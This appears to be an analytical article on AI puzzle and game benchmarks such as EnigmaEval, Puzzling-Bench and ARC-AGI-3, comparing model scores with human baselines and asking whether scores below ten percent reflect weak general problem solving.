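The reference site puzzles.wiki has a small example, which consists only of a shopping list: 2 bananas, 12 hamburger buns, 5 radishes, 1 watermelon, 4 live chickens and 3 parsnips. A solver might try several ideas:

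| Theory | Letters it produces |
|---|---|
| Take the first letter of each item | BHRWLP |
| Turn each number into a letter, with A as 1 | BLEADC |
| Use each number to pick a letter from its item, counting spaces | AUSWER |
| The same, ignoring spaces | ANSWER |

Nothing in the list tells the solver which theory is right. The evidence comes at the end, when the letters spell a word.

Most hunt puzzles have more steps. In another example on the site, the solver is given five Pokémon and has to realise that each one needs a number, which comes from its regional catalogue. Snivy is number 1 and gives its first letter, Typhlosion is number 6 and gives its sixth, and the five letters spell SOLVE. The national catalogue doesn't work because its numbers are far larger than the names are long. A solver who makes a mistake early in such a puzzle may not notice until the final letters spell nonsense.

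### What EnigmaEval contains

EnigmaEval is a collection of puzzles from real hunts, which the company Scale AI created in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety and MIT. The original version has 1,184 puzzles, as Scale AI's *EnigmaEval* explains, in two sets:

- **Normal (949 puzzles).** These come from events such as Puzzled Pint, a monthly evening for beginners in pubs and restaurants, and from Mark Halpin's unusual cryptic crosswords.
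- **Hard (235 puzzles).** These come from the MIT Mystery Hunt, Halpin's Labor Day Extravaganza and a puzzle blog. They take five or more complex steps, with little along the way to confirm that the solver is on track.

Each puzzle exists in its original format and as a transcription into text and separate images. Comparing a model's results on the two versions helps show whether it failed at solving the puzzle or at reading the page. The model writes out a solution and a final answer, and software checks whether the answer exactly matches the official one.

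The basic test is static because the model receives all the material at once. Scale AI also left out puzzles with interactive elements. EnigmaEval would become agentic if the model could search the web, run code and try out answers, as people do in a hunt.

Irpan (2026), who played in the 2026 Mystery Hunt on a team of 32, describes how much this helps. The team looked up old playlists and wrote scripts to test possibilities. On one puzzle, a script left hundreds of possible letter patterns. Irpan suggested an answer that fitted one of them and the theme, and it was correct when a teammate submitted it. The team also "backsolved" several puzzles, working out their answers from the metapuzzle without solving the puzzles themselves. A model that gets one try at an isolated puzzle cannot use any of these methods.

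### The scores so far

Among the first models tested, OpenAI's o1 scored highest in early 2025, with 7.05% on the normal set and 0% on the hard set. Of the 12 models for which Scale AI reports separate results, 11 scored zero on the hard set. The exception, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 0.14% over three runs, which amounts to solving one puzzle in one run.

Later results are available only for both sets combined:

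| Date | Model | Both sets combined |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | OpenAI's o1 | 5.7% |
| March 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro | 23.8% |
| July 2026 or later | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 39.3% |
| July 2026 or later | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.1% |
| July 2026 or later | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% |
| July 2026 or later | Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.4% |
| July 2026 or later | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.5% |

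The March score comes from Doroshenko's newsletter on AI benchmarks, and the last five come from Scale Labs' current *EnigmaEval* leaderboard. The top three are too close to rank because each score has a margin of error of almost three points. The dataset has shrunk to 1,161 puzzles, but that change is too small to explain the rise.

### Is the hard set still near zero?

As of July 2026, the research group Epoch AI states in its description of the benchmark that "frontier models still score near zero" on the hard set. The early 2025 results support this, but Epoch AI takes its data from Scale AI's leaderboard, which gives only combined scores for newer models.

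Those combined scores don't show how many of the hard puzzles Fable 5 solved. It could have solved none of the hard puzzles and about 49% of the normal ones, or 20% of the hard puzzles and about 44% of the normal ones, and both are equally plausible.

The leaderboard also includes no models from autumn 2026. Scale Labs has tested GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on other benchmarks but lists no EnigmaEval score for either. The best models may still score below ten percent on the hard set, but no published result shows this.

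Some evidence suggests that models can now solve puzzles of this kind. After the 2026 Mystery Hunt, people gave a few of its text-only puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. According to Irpan, it solved one called Imaginary Factorizations in 41 minutes. Irpan's team had got stuck after the first step and had to backsolve it. The model solved another in 16 minutes with five letters of help. Both puzzles were close to mathematics and coding, where models are strong, so these results are weak evidence about the average hunt puzzle.

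### How people do, and where models go wrong

EnigmaEval has no human baseline. The nearest one is in *PuzzleWorld* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which collected 667 Puzzled Pint puzzles, the same kind that appears in EnigmaEval's normal set. Nine novices and nine occasional puzzlers were each given four puzzles, with an hour per puzzle. The figures below include models added in an April 2026 revision of the paper.

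| Solver | Puzzles solved | Average progress through the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional puzzlers | 44.4% | 51.7% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 18.0% | 40.0% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 14.2% | 39.8% |
| Novices | 13.9% | 23.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 4.5% | 24.6% |

The novices' score comes from only five solved puzzles in 36 attempts. Li and colleagues assume a score of 100% for experts because top teams regularly finish a whole evening's puzzles in one to two hours.

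Teamwork seems to matter a lot. Scale AI describes a Puzzled Pint set as about seven puzzles that a team of beginners should finish in under two hours, while eating and drinking, but novices working alone solved one puzzle in seven.

Gemini 3 Pro got much further into the puzzles than the novices but finished only slightly more of them. Part of its lead in progress may come from the scoring, which relied on each solver's written explanation, because people may have left out steps. But o3's failures show how a model can do much of the work and still miss the answer. In one puzzle, it solved all the word clues but lost track of how four interlocking loops fitted together when it described them in text. Li and colleagues examined 30 of o3's failures by hand and attributed 16 to a step that involved spatial reasoning or sketching.

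In other cases, o3 settled on a theory too soon. One puzzle used musical notes to combine binary, Morse code and flag signals. The model identified the Morse code and stuck with that reading even when the results stopped making sense, much as Opus 4.7 stuck with its theories on ARC-AGI-3. On most puzzles, o3 failed to complete even the first step. o3 is a 2025 model, and newer ones may fail differently.

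### What it costs not to know the question

Hunt puzzles combine a hidden task with hard clues, obscure knowledge and awkward layouts, so a low score doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the hidden task. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) isolates that difficulty by hiding small logic puzzles in fictional letters, receipts and logbooks. The model has to notice the puzzle, solve it and act on the result. A program confirms that each puzzle has only one solution.

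Eisner tested 25 models on 600 of these puzzles. Most scored 9 to 37 points higher when they were told the question, but Grok 4.6 scored the same and GPT-6 Sol scored about 14 points lower. Finding the question is evidently an obstacle for many models, but not all. However, the documents are machine-generated, and a hunt puzzle can hide its task in far more ways.

### Puzzling-Bench: three-quarters solved

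Models do much better on a newer collection of human-written puzzles. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gathers 23,777 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people post riddles, ciphers and logic problems for others to solve. The person who posts a puzzle usually knows the answer and marks the correct reply.

The researchers tested nine models on the same 255 text-only puzzles, with tools switched off. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with 28.3%.

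Of the 193 puzzles on which every model returned an answer, 17 (about 9%) went unsolved. Many of these involve hidden messages, ciphers or cryptic clues, but at least one is hard because it seems to have more than one good answer. It asks what is gone before you know it, yet goes on and on. The official answer is "pi/pie", while GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 both answered "time", which seems about as good. The website tags the riddle "mathematics", but the models didn't see the tag. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 5% of the puzzles have more than one valid answer, so even a perfect solver might not score 100%.

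### Why the two benchmarks give such different scores

Part of the gap between 74.8% and 39.3% is due to newer models, since GPT-6.1 Sol has no listed score on EnigmaEval. But two models took both tests, and both did much worse on the hunt puzzles:

| Model | EnigmaEval | Puzzling-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.5% | 62.9% |

Difficulty is probably the main reason. Many of the Stack Exchange puzzles are riddles that need one good idea, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 84% of those. It solved only 55% of the 32 puzzles tagged "enigmatic", which means that working out the task is part of the challenge. These puzzles are the most like hunt puzzles, and for every model, "enigmatic" was one of the two hardest of the 12 most common tags.

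Images account for some of the gap. EnigmaEval's sources all mix text with grids, pictures or diagrams, while the 255 puzzles have no images. In a separate test on 100 Stack Exchange puzzles with images, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 64.5%, and 28.1% when the researchers withheld the images. The model could evidently use images quite well, so images alone don't make a puzzle unsolvable. Hunt puzzles may require more of the model, such as tracing a path through a completed grid.

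**Published answers** could inflate both sets of scores. On Puzzling-Bench, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 76.7% of puzzles from 2020 or earlier and 66.7% of those posted after its training data ended. With only 56 recent puzzles, the difference could be chance, and the model still solved most of the puzzles it couldn't have seen. EnigmaEval has no comparable check. Its puzzles came from online archives that also held the solutions, and Scale AI made the whole dataset public on 23 July 2026, so a high score from a model trained after that date would be harder to interpret.

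EnigmaEval's grading also differs from that of Puzzling-Bench, which uses a language model to accept correct answers that are worded differently. With exact matching alone, no model would have scored above 42.8% on Puzzling-Bench. Exact matching probably lowers scores much less on EnigmaEval, because hunt writers choose answers that a computer can check.

The other big difference is teamwork. Mystery Hunt puzzles are designed to challenge groups of experienced solvers over a weekend. Irpan's team included people who knew K-pop, card games and the video game Celeste, and it finished the hunt with the help of generous hints near the end. It also helped that teammates could take over when someone got stuck. Irpan got stuck on one puzzle late on Friday, as did a teammate brought in to help, and others solved it the next afternoon.

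Anyone on Stack Exchange can try a puzzle, and it counts as solved if one person succeeds. Sharma and colleagues also dropped 4,054 questions with no accepted answer, which may have removed some of the hardest. So the fact that people solved nearly all of the remaining puzzles doesn't show how many a typical visitor could solve.

Pooling answers from several models can also help. Of the 193 puzzles that all nine models answered, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 76.7%, while 91.2% were solved by at least one of the nine. To reach 91.2% as a group, the models would need a way to tell which answer was right. Teams in a puzzle hunt can often check by submitting a guess.

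## What scores below ten percent show about general problem solving

The table puts the eight benchmarks side by side. Dates are in 2026 unless marked.

| Benchmark | What the player must discover | Unit | Best dated result | What remains under ten percent | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Rules and goal | RHAE | 100%, GPT-6.2 Astra, Provider Adapter harness, November; 81.2%, Claude Fable 5.2, Standard harness, November | Several weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 (2.8%, October) | Median of the first-time players who completed each level |
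| DiG-bench | Rules and goal | Games won | 71.4% of all 70, Claude Opus 5, August; all 21 public games in one run, GPT-6 Astra with Schema, September | The 20 hardest games, where six of eight models won none (August) | At least one first-time winner per game |
| Witness | Which paths are valid | RHAE; runs finished | 68.1 over the first five levels, Claude Opus 5 with Prime Agent; 10 of 85 runs, GPT-6 Astra (both by September) | Runs finished, for 16 of 18 models | Mean of successful plays by team members |
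| MazeBench | How objects work, and where the gems are | Gems | 33 of 100, GPT-6 Astra with Schema, September | 13 of 14 models without Python, 6 of 11 with it | Median of the top 50 players: 29 gems |
| BuilderBench | A way to build each structure | Tasks solved | 7% of hard tasks, Gemini 3 Flash, March | Hard tasks, for all three models | None |
| LongPuzzleBench | Some rules, and which moves lead to dead ends | Objectives completed | 91.7%, GPT-6 Astra, September | Bolt Unscrew Hard, which no agent completed | One person, who completed everything |
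| Switch-and-gate mazes | What each object does | Mazes solved | 22% of 50, GPT-6 Astra, by 1 December | All 35 mazes with a switch and gate | None |
| EnigmaEval | The task itself | Puzzles solved | 39.3%, Claude Fable 5, July or later | Perhaps the hard set, with no separate scores since 2025 | None |

GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter but solved none of the switch mazes. This shows that a single low score is a poor measure of a model's general problem solving. The figures can't be used to rank the benchmarks by difficulty because their units differ.

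### Chollet's definition and the inference from it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet separated skill at a task from intelligence, which he defined as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out some weights, his measure averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how much a task differs from those the system has already encountered. Priors are the knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the practice it gets while learning. A system is more intelligent, in this sense, if it masters less familiar tasks with less prior knowledge and practice.

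A program can be very good at one skill and much less able to pick up new ones, which is the difference between skill and intelligence. Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, trained a tiny network, with 800,000 parameters, on 1,000 very hard sudokus, and it solved more than 99.9% of 422,786 others. The same design reached only about 36% on ARC-AGI tasks, each of which has its own rule.

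*ARC-AGI-3* lists several resources that an efficient learner might save, including data, time, compute and risk, but it counts only actions. It tries to control for priors by using games that require only core knowledge. This makes the games fair to people, but it can't remove what a model has learned in training. A high efficiency score could therefore come from fast learning, practice on similar tasks, or both.

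The argument from low scores is that people learn these puzzles quickly and models don't, so models lack a general ability that people have. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, made this argument from the preview of ARC-AGI-3 and concluded that systems good at static reasoning "lack the autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence".

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on nearly every level, ARC Prize reported. The claim that the best models learn these games slowly is no longer true. The inference might still hold for the other benchmarks, but only if nothing else explains the low scores.

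### Four rival explanations

The harness may lack memory or tools that the model needs. The scoring rule may give almost no credit for partial success. The human reference may come from unusually good or persistent players. The model may also be old. "Yes" in the table means the evidence supports the view that an explanation accounts for a large part of the low score, or of the apparent gap with people.

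| Low score | Memory or tools | Scoring rule | Human reference | Old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, under 1% at launch | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| DiG-bench, 0% on the hardest games | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Witness, 2 of 85 runs finished | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Untested |
| MazeBench, 0–2% without Python | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| BuilderBench, 7% of hard tasks | Untested | No | No reference | Likely |
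| LongPuzzleBench, 0% on Bolt Unscrew Hard | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Switch mazes, 0 of 35 | Likely | No | No reference | No |
| EnigmaEval, near 0% on the hard set | Likely | No | No reference | Likely |

Before ARC-AGI-3 opened, the foundation showed researchers only three of the public games and had them build harnesses, which it then tested on the others. In a variant of the game tr87, which wasn't one of the three, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In bp35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The model's score of zero without a harness therefore didn't indicate whether this harness would help.

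Later tests on Witness and MazeBench also produced large gains when models could run code. The evidence for the switch mazes is indirect. Models did far worse in a trial on other mazes without a text description of the current state, but nobody has published results for the 35 switch mazes with that text restored. The failures on Bolt Unscrew Hard are the hardest to attribute to missing tools, since ten models could run code and none finished, though the one-hour limit may still have stopped the best of them.

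Witness showed how a low completion rate can hide a lot of competent play. If a player has the same chance $q$ of solving each of $n$ levels in a row, the chance of finishing is $q^n$. With 20 levels, a player with an 80% chance of solving each level has about a 1% chance of finishing, and a player with a 95% chance per level has about a 36% chance.

DiG-bench shows a milder version of this effect. Zeng and colleagues report that in its three medium-effort runs in the basic harness, GPT-6 Astra completed an average of 118 of 193 levels (61%) but won only 8.7 of 21 games (41%). The effect is more extreme in Bolt Unscrew Hard, where Astra solved up to half the levels but received no credit for the objective. Partial credit would barely raise scores on the switch mazes, because the three original models made little progress on the long ones.

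A model's age does not always explain a low score. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna together in July 2026, but on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, Sol scored 7.8%, Terra 0.8% and Luna 0.2%. On MazeBench with Python, Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, scored lower than Fable 5, released in June.

The age of the scores is a more serious problem for BuilderBench and EnigmaEval's hard set, because the best later models have no published scores there. On DiG-bench, most models had won none of the 20 games in the two hardest tiers. A month later, GPT-6 Astra won four of the six public games in those tiers, in a maximum-effort run with the basic harness. Age can't explain the low scores on the switch mazes or Bolt Unscrew Hard, since Astra failed at both.

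### Which people set the standard?

The human baselines use very different standards (a median first-time player, any one solver, the top 50 and a single person), so they can't be compared directly.

The human result on ARC-AGI-3's public games depends on the measure, even when the players are the same. It is 100% if one success per game is enough, about 48% by OpenAI's estimate of the average tester's score, and 42% if the measure is the share of attempts that finished a game.

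DiG-bench's human score pools every player, so a fairer comparison would pool the models too. Battleday and colleagues report that their eight models together won 57 of the 70 games (81%), compared with 50 for Opus 5 alone. On the 20 hardest games, the model pool won nine (45%) and the human pool won all 20, though the human pool may have been much larger than eight.

Witness shows that the choice of reference can move a model's score across the ten-percent line. Ning and colleagues scored every run twice, first against the human action count and then against the shortest possible solution. Over all 20 levels, GPT-6 Astra Pro scores 12.8 percent by the first measure and 9.1 percent by the second, for the same moves. The shortest solution is a harsh standard because only a player who already knew the rules could expect to match it.

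Three of the benchmarks have no human results, so the claim that people learn their puzzles quickly is an assumption, though a plausible one for the simpler mazes.

### Hard logic puzzles in April and October

Davis and colleagues tested frontier models twice on three kinds of logic puzzle. Sudoku-Extreme is a set of very hard sudokus, Snowflake Sudoku uses joined hexagons of six cells each, and in Maze-Hard the model must find a shortest path through a 30×30 maze. These puzzles are static, so the model has the rules and the full puzzle from the start and gives one answer.

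| Model | Date and sample | Sudoku-Extreme | Snowflake Sudoku | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April, 200 of each | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April, 200 of each | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | April, 200 of each | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October, 50 of each | 54% | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October, 50 of each | 68% | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | October, 50 of each | 44% | 96% | 12% |

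The Snowflake columns aren't comparable, because the October puzzles came from a different version of the generator. For the other two kinds of puzzle, the researchers used fewer puzzles in October. They also set high reasoning effort, with limits of 100,000 output tokens and one hour per puzzle, but they don't report the April settings. Some of the improvement could come from more generous settings, but they are unlikely to account for most of a rise from 0 to 68%.

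The October scores probably understate what the models could do. On Maze-Hard, each model returned 16 to 18 malformed grids out of 50, almost always because one row had 29 characters instead of 30. That is a real error, but weak evidence about the models' ability to find a path. On Sudoku-Extreme, Opus 5.5 reached the token limit on 14 of the 50 puzzles and solved 27 of the other 36, or 75%.

In April, each model had failed 600 times in a row. Results within the next six months showed that these failures did not mark a limit on what language models could reason through.

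### How much can a few successes show?

Two finished runs out of 85 is 2.4%, but a model with a somewhat higher or lower true success rate could easily have produced the same result. A standard way to express this is the exact 95% interval. For $k$ successes in $n$ independent runs, the upper limit is the rate $p$ at which so few successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.025$$

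The lower limit comes from the same calculation for $k$ or more successes. With no successes, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$.

| Result | Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness runs, Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 85 | 2.4% | 0.3–8.2% |
| Witness runs, GPT-6 Astra | 10 of 85 | 11.8% | 5.8–20.6% |
| All mazes, three original models | 6 of 150 | 4.0% | 1.5–8.5% |
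| All mazes, Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 4 of 50 | 8.0% | 2.2–19.2% |
| Switch mazes, GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 35 | 0% | 0–10.0% |
| BuilderBench hard tasks, Gemini 3 Flash | 2 of 27 | 7.4% | 0.9–24.3% |
| Sudoku-Extreme in April, GPT-5.4 | 0 of 200 | 0% | 0–1.8% |

Several of these results don't settle whether the true solve rate is below ten percent. Astra's Witness result is above ten percent, but its interval extends well below that. The BuilderBench result, though below ten percent, is also consistent with a true solve rate of 20 percent.

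The intervals are too narrow as estimates for new puzzles, because the runs aren't independent. Witness has 17 games with five runs each, and a model that finds a game easy will tend to do well in all five. If $m$ runs share each puzzle and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of runs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

In the maze test, three models played each maze. If their results on the same maze had a correlation of 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the 150 runs would carry as much information as 75 independent ones. The 4% success rate would then have an interval of about 0.8% to 11%. Combining the models also hides that Opus 4.8 succeeded four times and the other two once each.

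The result in the last row of the table has the narrowest interval, but it went out of date fastest. A large sample gives a more precise estimate for the model tested, but it doesn't make the result apply to the next model.

### Earthborne Rangers: practice without improvement

Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model performs on a new puzzle. Chollet's definition is about learning, so another reasonable test is to have a model play one game repeatedly and see whether its score rises. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports a test of this kind from July, using Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives.

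The models received the rulebook, a card database and a map. They played the opening of the game 10 or 30 times, could take notes, and knew that only the last 20% of the playthroughs would count. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs. All three stayed far below the one expert, who completed 20 of 21 objectives.

Fatigue is one of two problems in the records that a learner could have fixed. It removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 cards a round and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds.

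The models also tried few starting decks. A player can choose among 32 broad types, and Epoch AI thinks the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Each model used a single type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, even though practice scores didn't count and it could have tried others without penalty.

This is good evidence of a learning problem, because hidden rules and a lack of opportunity can't explain it. Epoch AI also tried code execution, Claude Code and Codex in a few informal experiments and saw no significant improvement. But nobody has shown how much a human beginner would improve in ten playthroughs. The expert already knew the game well, and Epoch AI says that mastering it can take dozens.

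A strategy guide written by an experienced player initially added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Epoch AI later noted that a better guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. The models may therefore be better at applying a lesson than at discovering one, much as Gemini 3.1 Pro could win DiG-bench games once it knew the rules. All three models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which did reuse its own discoveries over tens of thousands of actions in MazeBench.

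### Are the remaining low scores a real gap?

The best case that scores below ten percent show weak general problem solving starts with failures by strong recent models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved none of the switch mazes, and no agent finished Bolt Unscrew Hard. In the basic harness, Astra also lost most of its attempts at DiG-bench's hardest public games. Better memory, partial credit and newer models have already raised many other scores, so the remaining failures deserve more attention than ARC-AGI-3's launch scores did.

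Some of these failures also look alike, in that the agent had chances to learn something useful and either didn't take them or didn't learn the right lesson. GPT-5.6 Sol usually went back into the same dead end in Bolt Unscrew. The models in the switch mazes hardly experimented, and those in Earthborne Rangers kept their favourite decks.

The uneven results could be a sign of limited generality. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models reason well where their training covers the subject and they can check their answers, while human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. Battleday and colleagues suspect that models do well on many short games because companies now train them on a vast range of similar environments. If that is right, a model's score on a game may show how well its training covered similar ones.

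But people's results are uneven too. Everyone who tried one particular public game in ARC-AGI-3 finished it, while most people failed at some of the others. There is also modest evidence that training on puzzles builds a broader ability. After Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on Witness games, its average score on four outside tests of rule-finding and hypothesis-testing rose by 4.1 points (95% interval 2.1 to 6.2), though the gains were clear on only two of the four.

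The more basic objection is that the remaining low scores come from poorly controlled tests. There are few or no human results to compare them with, the switch mazes use a picture-only interface, and Bolt Unscrew Hard has a one-hour limit. The experiments on repeated dead ends used Sol, and those on Earthborne Rangers used still older models, so neither shows that the best models of December 2026 have the same weakness.

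The low scores are reasonable evidence that some agents are bad at learning from unproductive actions. They don't support the broader claim that current models lack general problem solving, which would be hard to reconcile with Astra's record on unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games. The simplest way to test the narrower claim would be to give the 35 switch mazes to people who have never seen them, and to current models both with and without the text description. If people soon tried the switch and the models still didn't, even with the text, it would be much harder to blame the interface.
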